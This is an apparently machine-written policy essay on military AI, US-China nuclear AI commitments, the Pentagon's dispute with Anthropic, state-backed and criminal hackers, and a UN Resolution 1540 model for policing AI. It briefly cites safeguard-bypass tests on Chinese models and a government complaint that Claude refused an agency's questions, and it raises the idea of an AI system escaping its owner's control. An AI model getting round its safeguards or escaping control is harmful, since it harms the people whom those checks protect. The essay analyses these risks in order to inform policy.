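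Both leaders probably gave up little by making the commitment. Sullivan said nobody had feared that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The readout mentions no inspections and does not define human control. AI could still interpret radar data and draw up options for a leader who has ten minutes to choose. For other weapons, the two presidents stressed only that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

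### Why a rival might drop limits anyway

The pressure to remove human approval comes mainly from speed. In 2025 researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, according to its review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records, published in The Jerusalem Post. If an officer spent two hours checking the system's result, the process would still be about 24 times as fast as before. But the check would take up more than 99% of the total time, so any commander who wanted to go faster would look for ways to shorten it.

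Jamming adds to the pressure to let drones fire without human approval. If an enemy cuts a drone's radio link, its operator can't approve a strike, so the drone has to give up the attack or act alone. Jamestown reports that Chinese military researchers value DeepSeek's smaller models partly because they can run on board a drone that has lost its connection. Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that could recognize and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 kilometers per hour.

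Each country can also cite the other's military AI as a reason for its own. The American military aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025, which officials described as an answer to China's larger numbers. China's PLA wants AI throughout its command, targeting, supply and weapon systems, a program it calls "intelligentized warfare". Ta Nea's *Κίνα* (2026) describes a November 2026 report to the US Congress that concluded China was trying to evade export controls to get the advanced chips this requires. A chip shortage could limit what the PLA does with AI, but the PLA would not have chosen that limit and would presumably go past it when it could.

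Procurement records show that the PLA wants models it can run itself. In October 2024 it asked for models from the Chinese company Zhipu on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China collected these notices in a joint investigation. They also reported that people associated with a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and did not describe what was discussed.

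A developer cannot refuse individual requests to a model that the army runs on its own servers. The records therefore support the claim that the PLA's AI would not refuse harmful tasks, but they do not show whether an officer has to approve its actions. They also show only what the PLA wanted to buy, and the two committees identified no live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. Jamestown found dozens of notices naming DeepSeek over six months, on a procurement site that posts about 25,000 notices a day. *Red Lines*, a 2026 CNAS report that Huxiu published in Chinese as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), concluded that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that high energy use and slow responses had kept the military from deploying them widely.

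People often cite tests of Chinese models' safeguards as evidence that a rival's AI would be unrestricted. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without any such trick, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models released by nine large Chinese companies, according to Arab48. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

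This matters a good deal for small attackers, who must either accept a model's safeguards or remove them, but it is much weaker evidence about a rival power. A state that owns a model can remove its refusals however strong they are, and a developer that builds weak refusals into its public models might still build careful controls for the army.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

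A defending state may object to restrictions as well. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, but talks over the terms of use broke down early in 2026. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

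In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label allowed the department to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On August 27 a federal court in California struck down the designation under one law, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other by two votes to one.

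According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a violation of its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the Department of War to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. It held that Anthropic could be a risk without any hostile motive, but the dissenting judge thought the law required one.

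Control over the model was also in dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that, by the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges still thought it significant that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The PLA's interest in running models on its own servers may reflect a similar wish not to depend on a company's choices.

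The department did accept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its agreements with OpenAI, though OpenAI's terms may differ from Anthropic's in important details. Its directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, required the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Its dispute with Anthropic was therefore at least partly about who sets the limits and whether the model might enforce them during a mission.

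Claude was still useful in war despite the limits. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On November 20 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader set of uses than the two exceptions Anthropic had sought in the talks.

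The case was still open in late November, and the designation that the appeals court had upheld remained in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

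### Comparing the two handicaps

A defender's chances against a rival power depend on how its handicap compares with the rival's. In the simple contest at parity, a defender that keeps half its effectiveness wins 33% of the time against an unrestricted rival. If the rival's own limits leave it 60% of its effectiveness, the defender wins 45% of the time and needs a lead of only 1.2 to 1 to be evenly matched, instead of 2 to 1. If both sides keep half their effectiveness, the restrictions cancel out. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either side's real handicap.

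How much the two sides' handicaps differ will also depend on the kind of conflict. A rival's cyber units will almost certainly use models that do not refuse to attack. They can also keep human approval without losing much, because an intelligence agency that plans to stay in a network for five years can wait an afternoon for an officer to approve a target. A defender whose models refuse to examine exploits would therefore have a handicap that its rival does not. It could remove most of that difference by giving vetted staff models that refuse less, without letting those models act on their own.

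Combat between drones or missiles is harder for a defender that requires human approval. If a rival's drones choose their own targets, a defender that waits for an officer to approve each shot may lose before the officer answers. But even cautious militaries have accepted some automatic fire in self-defense. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without a person approving each shot. A restricted defender could similarly authorize automatic fire against attacking drones in advance, and still require approval before striking a building or a crewed aircraft.

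Both states say they will keep a person in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so that limit should not put either at a disadvantage as long as both mean it.

A rival that removed every limit on its AI might not benefit. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign had to check their model's work because it invented findings, and a military that skipped such checks would waste effort on false leads. Removing the controls that keep a system contained could be worse, since the system might damage the rival's own networks. A system that escaped the rival's control could also attack the defender.

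### Signs an outsider could look for

Inspectors would find it hard to verify that an army's AI requires human approval. The army could switch off the requirement the day after they left, because it usually depends on the software around the model. Inspectors could ask to cut a drone's radio link and see whether it abandons its attack, but they could not be sure that every other drone ran the same software. China and the United States could start discussing such demonstrations in the AI dialogue they agreed to in September 2026.

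Staffing is harder to fake. If one officer supervises 200 drones and each needs one decision a minute, the officer has 0.3 seconds for each decision. Approval would then be meaningless even if the software required it. An outsider who knew the number of operators, the number of drones and how often each drone needs a decision could work out whether the operators had time to judge what they were approving.

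A tender that requires manual confirmation before firing, or a training manual that covers what a crew should do when the link fails, would be better evidence of doctrine than a minister's speech because it is more specific. Analysts could also watch whether Chinese military researchers keep asking for human oversight as their models become more reliable. If those requests faded while tenders began to specify automatic engagement, the PLA would probably be giving up human approval before firing.

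Combat would provide the most direct evidence. Investigators could recover software from captured drones, measure the time between spotting a target and firing, and see whether drones keep attacking under heavy jamming. After a cyberattack, they could check logs for pauses at important steps, which might indicate that someone had to approve them. If a third country used Chinese drones in a war, some of this evidence could come sooner, although the versions China exports may have different limits from the ones it keeps.

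## Attackers between small groups and great powers

Many attackers who do serious harm fall between small groups and rival powers. North Korea's hackers steal billions of dollars, though the country cannot compete with the United States or China in building AI. A ransomware syndicate can disrupt a country's hospitals without having territory or an army. This middle tier also includes groups that work for a state or under its protection, and companies that sell hacking tools to governments.

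### Sanctioned states

The FBI (2025) blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on or about February 21, 2025. Gerut (2026) puts the country's total thefts for 2025 at a record $2 billion. The FBI (2024) had already blamed the same hackers, whom it calls TraderTraitor, for stealing $308 million from a Japanese exchange.

The human approval steps that limit restricted AI offer little protection if an attacker controls what the approver sees. Hackers defeated a similar safeguard in the Bybit theft. They first compromised a developer's computer at the company whose software Bybit used to authorize transfers. Bybit's staff then saw an ordinary transfer on their screens and approved it, but what they signed gave the hackers control of the wallet.

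On October 29, 2026, TraderTraitor took more than four times as much from Binance, another exchange. According to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*, the theft took 20 minutes and was worth nearly 20% of North Korea's annual economic output. Experts think the group may have only a dozen or so members. That is about the size of a criminal team in RAND's OC3 tier, but a state trains and shelters these hackers.

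North Korean groups mostly use AI to do familiar work faster. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) describes their methods, and IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarizes them. In one week in June, a group called TraderTraitor posed as recruiters for three fake companies. Another group made more than 100 phishing documents, dozens of them within minutes. Two groups had started using ARTEX, free software that lets an AI agent test networks for weaknesses. Microsoft judged that people still directed all the operations.

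AI has also helped less skilled North Koreans, though on a much smaller scale. Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor to write malware. In three months, the group obtained data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets holding up to $12 million. TraderTraitor took about 500 times that amount from Binance, so skill and preparation still seem to matter a great deal.

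North Korea also places thousands of remote IT workers in Western companies under false identities, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The workers use AI to write résumés and interview answers and to keep the details of several invented people consistent. Accomplices in the United States host the laptops that employers send, so the workers appear to be there. Volz, in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*, reports that one such scheme took more than $3 million from 70 companies between 2019 and 2025. That is only about $43,000 per company, but these workers can also steal data or extort money.

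These workers are hard to screen out. Microsoft advises employers to distrust candidates who cannot appear on camera, but the FBI has found North Koreans paying Americans to appear in their place. The FBI recommends several layers of checks that continue after hiring.

North Korea has little to fear from retaliation because attacking it would risk nuclear war and it is already under heavy sanctions. Investigators named the North Korean group TraderTraitor within a day of the Binance theft, so better attribution would have done little to deter it.

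Iran's hackers more often aim to disrupt. In late 2023, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into at least 75 industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as pumps. At least 34 belonged to American water systems. Many controllers still had their default password. OpenAI later found that the group had asked ChatGPT for default passwords to industrial equipment, which the group could have looked up without AI.

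The United States imposed sanctions on six Iranian officials over the intrusions. It also bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and used force against Iran again in 2026, for reasons other than hacking. An opponent already under attack has less reason to hold back, and in April 2026 the FBI and five other government bodies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were again exploiting industrial controllers across American critical infrastructure.

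### Groups with a state behind them

Some attackers are businesses whose main customer is a state. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, and two Chinese police officers. It alleged that i-Soon hacked for China's security and police ministries at a price of $10,000 to $75,000 per email inbox. According to the department, the company's customers included at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, and it also hacked targets on its own initiative and tried to sell what it found.

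Such a company can use the open-weight models that its country's developers publish, and a government client might give it something better. Its employees are safe from arrest as long as they stay in their own country. All ten defendants were still at large when the department announced the charges. A government that uses contractors can also deny responsibility for what they do, especially when the contractors choose some targets themselves.

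Other groups do favors for their government in exchange for protection, or simply avoid attacking anyone in their own country. They are less secure, because a government that only tolerates hackers can arrest them when they become an embarrassment. In January 2022, Russia detained members of the ransomware group REvil at the request of the United States, a few weeks before it invaded Ukraine and its cooperation with the United States collapsed.

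### Ransomware syndicates

A syndicate gets much of its strength from dividing up the work. Microsoft (2026) describes an economy in which some criminals sell access to networks, others steal passwords or write malicious software, and ransomware operators combine what the others supply. AlphV, one of the largest syndicates, supplied its software to partners who carried out the attacks and shared the ransoms. The FBI estimated that by September 2023 AlphV had attacked more than 1,000 organizations and collected nearly $300 million.

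In February 2024 an AlphV partner got into Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States, through a remote-access portal that lacked multifactor authentication. Pharmacies and hospitals could not process claims for weeks. The company paid a $22 million ransom, but the attack exposed the records of about 190 million people and cost its parent company roughly $3 billion in 2024.

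Syndicates can pay people to adapt open-weight models, and some criminals misuse hosted ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. A syndicate with experienced staff can presumably do more.

The police can reach a syndicate's servers and money more easily than its leaders. The FBI seized several of AlphV's websites in December 2023 and gave hundreds of victims a tool to recover their files. AlphV's administrator responded by encouraging partners to attack hospitals, which the group had previously discouraged. The attack on Change Healthcare followed two months later. Limited punishment made the group more reckless in the short term, although it shut down soon after collecting the ransom.

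### Firms that sell intrusion tools

A government without skilled hackers can buy hacking tools from a company. The Israeli firm NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. In 2019, Pegasus infected about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp. According to testimony in WhatsApp's lawsuit, NSO normally charged European governments $7 million for the ability to hack 15 phones at a time.

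Intrusion firms have offices, investors and bank accounts, so they are the most exposed to ordinary legal penalties. The United States restricted exports to one such firm, NSO, in 2021, and in May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. NSO was still operating when a judge later reduced the damages to about $4 million but barred it from targeting WhatsApp again.

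These companies can buy commercial AI like anyone else. They also do much the same work as the security firms that qualify for less restricted models, so a provider that vets applicants needs to ask who each applicant's customers are. Even a firm that sells only to trusted governments can lose control of its tools. In October 2025 a former executive at the defense contractor L3Harris pleaded guilty to stealing components for hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. The company had made the components exclusively for the US government and its allies.

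### Why this tier may be the hardest for a restricted defender

Middle-tier attackers can keep an operation going long enough to find the step where a restricted defender is slow or unable to act. In the Binance theft, the hackers moved more than $300 million a minute. A defense that had to wait half an hour for an official's approval would have been useless. An exchange can prepare by allowing its AI to suspend withdrawals at once, with a person deciding when to resume them. Limits are harder to design for an AI that guards against fake employees, who use accounts the company gave them. An AI that could suspend any suspicious worker without review would probably lock out many honest ones.

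These attackers can also use weapons they could not have built. In 2017 North Korea released WannaCry, a program that locked users' files for ransom. It spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries using an attack method that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost. Stolen AI weights could be more useful than a stolen attack method, because a model could still find new flaws after one is patched. North Korea's remote workers could help it steal weights if an AI company or one of its suppliers hired them.

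Commey's equations allow for attackers who choose how hard to try to get a model. Effort rises with the value of access and falls with its cost, but each extra unit of effort brings a smaller benefit. Suppose an attacker gets nothing without effort, effort and its cost are both scaled to 1, and the discount rate is 0.35. If access becomes ten times as valuable, the attacker's average wait for it falls from about 15 months to about 6. An attacker who can earn billions from one theft therefore has good reason to pursue a frontier model, even if most attempts fail.

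Money is no longer an obvious obstacle for North Korea. The hackers still had about $3.6 billion from the Binance theft after Binance's partners froze part of it. Renting the 64 accelerators that Kimi K3 needs costs $92,000 a month, so $3.6 billion could rent 1,000 such installations for more than three years. The hackers would lose some of the money in laundering, and a sanctioned state cannot openly rent that many chips. North Korea might hire resellers to rent them, as it already hires people to host laptops.

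For this kind of attack, North Korea has some of a state's abilities and a criminal's incentives. A great power would find the same theft much less tempting. The $3.6 billion is about 11% of North Korea's annual output but only about 0.02% of China's, and China has far more trade to lose.

### Whether a rival power would give a proxy frontier AI

A middle-tier attacker would become much more dangerous if a rival power gave it a frontier model. Lieber and Press argued that states won't give terrorists nuclear weapons, because the victim would probably trace the weapon to the sponsor and could destroy the sponsor in retaliation. A sponsor would also have to trust the group not to sell the bomb or use it on a different target.

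States have been much more willing to share conventional weapons. In the 1980s the United States gave Afghan fighters roughly 2,000 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, and later spent years trying to buy back the unused ones. In July 2014 a missile launched from territory held by Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine destroyed a Malaysian airliner and killed 298 people. International investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade, although Russia denied involvement. Western governments imposed sanctions, but tracing the launcher did not lead to anything close to the retaliation that would follow a nuclear attack.

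States also share cyber work with outsiders, who sometimes act without approval. In August 2024 the FBI and other American agencies reported that hackers working for Iran's government were also selling network access to ransomware gangs, including AlphV. The agencies thought the government had probably not approved the ransomware work, because the hackers worried that the government might monitor their cryptocurrency. A government that uses such hackers would have reason to fear that they would sell a frontier model.

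Whether AI resembles a nuclear bomb or a conventional weapon depends partly on what the sponsor hands over.

| What the sponsor provides | Can the proxy copy it? | Can the sponsor withdraw it? | Likely response if the victim traces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | No | Hardly | Devastating retaliation |
| Portable missile | Not easily | Hardly | Usually sanctions or limited force |
| Frontier model weights | Yes, at almost no cost | No | Depends on the attack |
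| Hosted access to a frontier model | No | Yes, at any time | Depends on the attack |
| A finished exploit | Yes | No, but a patch may make it useless | Usually mild |

Giving away weights would harm the sponsor even if no one retaliated, because it would permanently hand over one of the sponsor's most valuable technologies, and the weights might reach its main rival. A sponsor can avoid most of that harm by hosting the model itself and letting the proxy send requests. It could also use its own AI to find a software flaw and give the proxy a working exploit. That would look like an ordinary transfer of cyber tools, a risk states already take, and the victim might never learn that a frontier model was involved.

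Helping a proxy make a biological weapon would be closer to the nuclear case, because a victim that traced a deadly outbreak to the sponsor would be under enormous pressure to retaliate. The sponsor's own people might also catch the disease. A rival power might therefore help a proxy steal data or shut down a pipeline but refuse to help it make a pathogen.

Open-weight models make the sponsor's choice less important. If they trail the best closed models by four to seven months, a proxy can get nearly the same ability by waiting that long. A sponsor might still provide intelligence about targets, experienced staff and a safe place to work, which a downloaded model does not.

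### Whether their motives make them easier to stop

Middle-tier attackers may well be less dangerous than their abilities suggest. Most want money or the survival of a regime, and neither goal usually requires killing many people. A ransomware gang needs victims who can still pay. North Korea needs a working cryptocurrency market to turn stolen assets into money it can spend, so it would gain little by destroying it. Attackers with these motives also respond to lower profits, unlike someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

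Defenders can lower those profits even after a successful attack. According to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026), Binance's partners froze nearly $3 billion within the first day, and the FBI published 628 addresses for other companies to block. Restricted AI can do much of the tracing, since tracing means following payments through public records. Binance also replaced about 95% of the stolen assets with its own money, so the theft did not ruin its customers.

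But strong defenses may not discourage an attacker when the prize is this large. A 1% chance of keeping $3.6 billion is worth $36 million, which would pay a dozen hackers for a long time. TraderTraitor can afford to keep trying the best-defended exchanges in the world, while a gang attacking a small manufacturer might move on to an easier victim.

Attackers who want money can also do damage far beyond what they earn. WannaCry raised only about $140,000 in ransoms, yet it led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. UN experts estimated in 2024 that cyber theft and other illicit finance could be paying for about 40% of North Korea's programs for weapons of mass destruction. A regime that steals to survive may also become much more destructive if it expects to fall.

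A catastrophe is easier to prevent in this tier than in the others because its members have mostly had no reason to seek one, so a restricted defender may be able to prevent it. Keeping ordinary losses tolerable is harder. According to the Justice Department (2026), Americans reported more than $20 billion in cybercrime losses in one year, a 26% increase.

### Why no single line separates enough from too little

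Restricted AI could be clearly sufficient against an attacker with a thousandth of the defender's resources and insufficient against one with equal resources. Middle-tier attackers have resources between these two levels. The table uses the earlier simple contest to show how much a defender loses at several illustrative leads if restrictions halve its effectiveness.

| Resource lead | Chance of winning, unrestricted | Chance of winning, restricted | Percentage points lost |
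|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 30 to 1 | 96.8% | 93.8% | 3.0 |
| 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 83.3% | 7.6 |
| 3 to 1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 15.0 |
| Parity | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7 |

As the defender's lead shrinks, the restrictions weaken its defense more and more, but there is no point at which the defense suddenly fails. A defender that can survive an occasional theft might accept a lead of 10 to 1, while one guarding a water supply might find 100 to 1 inadequate.

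The defender's lead also depends on whom the attacker targets. The American economy is nearly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but a North Korean team attacking an American company with three security employees could outnumber them. Restricted AI might therefore be enough to protect the US government's networks from North Korea but not that company's.

An attacker can also become much stronger without hiring anyone. A ransomware syndicate that steals a frontier model's weights, or a contractor whose government gives it access to a better model, may gain in a day capabilities that would otherwise take months to develop. A defender that concluded last year that it could keep its restrictions and still defend against North Korea should reassess after a major theft of weights or a new open-weight release.

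## Resolution 1540 as a model for joint policing by great powers

A defender can accept more limits on its own AI if fewer dangerous attackers get hold of a powerful model. No country can arrange this alone, because a group that fails to get what it needs in one country can try another. Rival great powers have already agreed on a common rule for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The UN's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every country to keep these weapons from non-state actors, meaning people and groups that do not act for a government.

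### Why the Council acted

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments feared that terrorists would get far deadlier weapons. They also discovered that A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, had been running a private network that supplied enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on television. His customers were states, but many of his suppliers were private firms and middlemen. The existing treaties bound only governments, and some of the suppliers worked in countries that had no law against what they did.

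President George W. Bush called for a resolution in September 2003. The Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) negotiated among themselves for months before showing a draft to the ten elected members. China objected to a passage on interdiction, or stopping suspicious shipments in transit, and the sponsors removed it. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on April 28, 2004.

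### What states have to do

The resolution gives states three main duties. They must "refrain from providing any form of support to non-State actors" that seek these weapons. They must outlaw making, acquiring, possessing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons, and attempting, assisting or financing any of these acts. They must also control related materials by tracking and guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports.

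These duties bind every UN member because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Other parts of the resolution are only requests. For example, the Council "decides" that states shall pass laws but "calls upon" them to report what they have done. The required laws must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution defines neither word, so each state can largely choose how strict to make them.

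### A slow and uneven record

A committee of all 15 Council members collects the national reports and tries to match states that need help with others that offer it, but it cannot punish a state that does nothing. The Council first set up the committee for no more than two years but has kept extending its mandate, most recently to November 2032.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reviewed the results on the resolution's twentieth anniversary. The committee's 2022 review put global implementation at 56%, about 6% higher than in 2016. That figure is the share of boxes filled in on the committee's forms, so an unenforced law can count as much as one that works. States struggle to get technical help through the committee. In March 2024 the committee's chair told the Council that full implementation "remains a long-term task". The Stimson Center also cites a complaint that lawyers,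 accountants and other professionals who help arrange illicit trade often escape regulation, a gap that North Korea has exploited.

It is hard to tell how many attacks the resolution has prevented, because terrorists rarely used such weapons before 2004 either. It did not stop the Islamic State from using mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015, according to investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The resolution requires states to pass criminal laws, but these do little good in territory that no government controls.

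Some governments also objected that the Council had no right to legislate for the whole world. States normally take on such duties by negotiating and signing a treaty. India said it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its own parliament. Hyuk Kim (2024) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that some states feared for their right to self-defense and pointed out that the Council might use coercive measures against states as well as non-state actors. The resolution's supporters could answer that a treaty would have taken years and bound only the countries that signed it, whereas the resolution quickly bound every country. But governments that had no part in writing a rule may have less interest in enforcing it.

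### An equivalent for AI

Great powers can compete with each other and still share an interest in not arming anyone else. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have gained much from a terrorist getting a nuclear bomb. In the 1970s both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, even though each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other.

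In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain great powers (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), but consider terrorists too unpredictable to deter. They would therefore limit what terrorists can obtain, by controlling three things:

- **Chips.** Sellers of the most advanced AI chips would need a license naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centers and compare the chips there with the declared inventory, helped by tamper-evident cameras. Chips could also carry software that reports their location.
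- **Model weights.** Developers would protect the parameters of the most capable models from hackers and from their own staff, some of whom might leak a model out of conviction.
- **Safeguards.** AI companies would check who their customers are and block dangerous requests, as DNA companies screen orders for known pathogens.

The table shows how these proposals might fit the duties in Resolution 1540. The wording in the last column is a suggestion, since no government has proposed such a text.

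| Duty | Under Resolution 1540 | Possible duty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| No state support | Give no help to non-state actors seeking the weapons | Give such groups no frontier weights, hosted access or advanced chips |
| Criminal law | Outlaw making, trading and using the weapons, and helping or paying others to do so | Outlaw stealing or selling frontier weights, smuggling chips, and stripping out safeguards to prepare a mass attack |
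| Security | Account for materials and guard them | Keep a register of advanced chips; set minimum security for weights |
| Trade | License exports and check who will use them | License chip sales; check the customers of cloud companies |
| Reporting | Tell the committee about laws and controls | Also report stolen weights, missing chips and serious misuse |

Part of this would need no new resolution. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw the development of biological weapons by terrorists, whatever tools they use, so it covers a terrorist who uses AI to develop a pathogen. It also defines "related materials" to include technology on a country's own control list, so a government could bring a model that designs pathogens under the existing duties by adding it to that list. Cyberattacks are the larger gap, because the resolution covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

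An AI resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 would also miss some of the attackers who most need watching. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under a state's lawful authority, which excludes a government's own hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues count small pariah states among the "rogue actors" they want to keep from getting AI chips. Restricting North Korea would therefore require separate sanctions, as it does for nuclear weapons.

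### Chips resemble uranium, but models do not

Chips are the best comparison with nuclear material because they are physical, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and an AI model's performance depends heavily on the computing power used to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between computing power and performance. But small attackers mostly download models rather than build them. A register of chips might stop a gang from running thousands of agents, though Kim notes that anyone can rent chips through a cloud service without moving hardware across a border. Cloud companies would therefore have to know who their customers are as well as where their chips are.

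Model weights are much harder to police than uranium, because one stolen copy can supply every criminal in the world, while uranium stolen for one bomb makes only one. If ten developers have comparable models, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Common security standards that cut each developer's risk to 1% would lower that chance to about 10%. But if one of the ten publishes its weights, the other nine gain almost nothing from guarding theirs.

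Most uses of AI are harmless, which makes a list of forbidden items hard to write. Kim cites an American rule from 2020 that restricted software for analyzing satellite and aerial images. The rule identified the software partly by its use of a deep convolutional neural network, and companies objected that this described an ordinary technique for recognizing images. A buyer can also change what a model does after the sale, so an honest statement of purpose on an export form may be out of date within weeks. For example, researchers retrained a daytime surveillance model to detect people at night using infrared images and none of the original data.

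Private ownership of AI need not prevent great powers from policing it jointly, since Resolution 1540 already obliges states to control what private companies do with dangerous chemicals and pathogens. Governments would also have fewer places to inspect, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while there are thousands of chemical plants and biological laboratories.

### Who would give up open-weight models?

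Both Chinese and American companies publish strong open-weight models. If they withheld these models, the companies would lose customers and their countries would lose influence. Great powers give up nothing similar by guarding uranium, since none of them wants to sell it to terrorists.

A simple game with invented numbers shows why the difference between physical materials and AI models matters. Suppose each of two great powers gives up 15 units to police, and complete policing by both is worth 20 to each. With physical materials, each power can secure its own half, which is worth 10 to each of them. With models that anyone can copy, neither power gains anything unless both take part.

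| What the two powers do | Physical materials | Models anyone can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both police | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only one polices | −5 for that power, 10 for the other | −15 for that power, 0 for the other |
| Neither polices | 0 each | 0 each |

With physical materials at this cost, each power would prefer to let the other do the policing. If the cost fell below 10, as it may well for guarding uranium, each would police its own half even without an agreement. With AI models, a power that expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too, but loses badly if the other doesn't. It would also be tempted to cheat if it could win customers worth more than 5 units from the power that kept its word.

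An agreement about publishing models would at least be easy to monitor, since nobody can publish a model in secret, but a government would learn of a violation only when it was too late to recall the weights. A state could also pass off a deliberate release as a theft.

A total ban would probably fail. Governments that lost access to Mythos and Fable under an American licensing rule in June 2026 will not want to give up models that nobody can switch off. The two powers might more easily agree to test each model before publication and withhold only those that would give substantial help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure.

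### From terrorists to rival states

Even if governments could agree on what to control, they might disagree about whom to keep it from. According to Kim, export licensing officials consider the item, its destination, its declared use and its user. With AI, the item is hard to define, the destination means little when software travels over the internet, and the declared use can change. The decision therefore depends heavily on the user.

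Most governments would refuse to sell to a well-known terrorist organization, but they disagree about many other buyers. A foreign ministry may judge a buyer by how friendly the buyer's country is, and that country may take a refusal as a sign that it is the real target. Kim warns that this could gradually shift the focus of Resolution 1540 from non-state actors to states and draw governments into rivalries they want to avoid. He thinks governments first need a common understanding of how to tell non-state actors from states.

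A worldwide register of chips would help to find smugglers who supply criminals, but it would also help the United States enforce its chip restrictions on China, so China has good reason to refuse it. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

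Amending the resolution would be difficult too. Any permanent member can veto a new text, and the Stimson Center called expansion "highly aspirational" given the tensions between states. The Council addressed the risks of emerging technology in a 2016 resolution, so governments could start by applying their existing duties to AI. A smaller group of countries that make chips or train frontier models might also agree on common controls, as nuclear suppliers did. Fewer countries would have to agree, but those outside the group could complain, as some did in 2004, that others had written the rules for them.

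### What the United States and China have agreed

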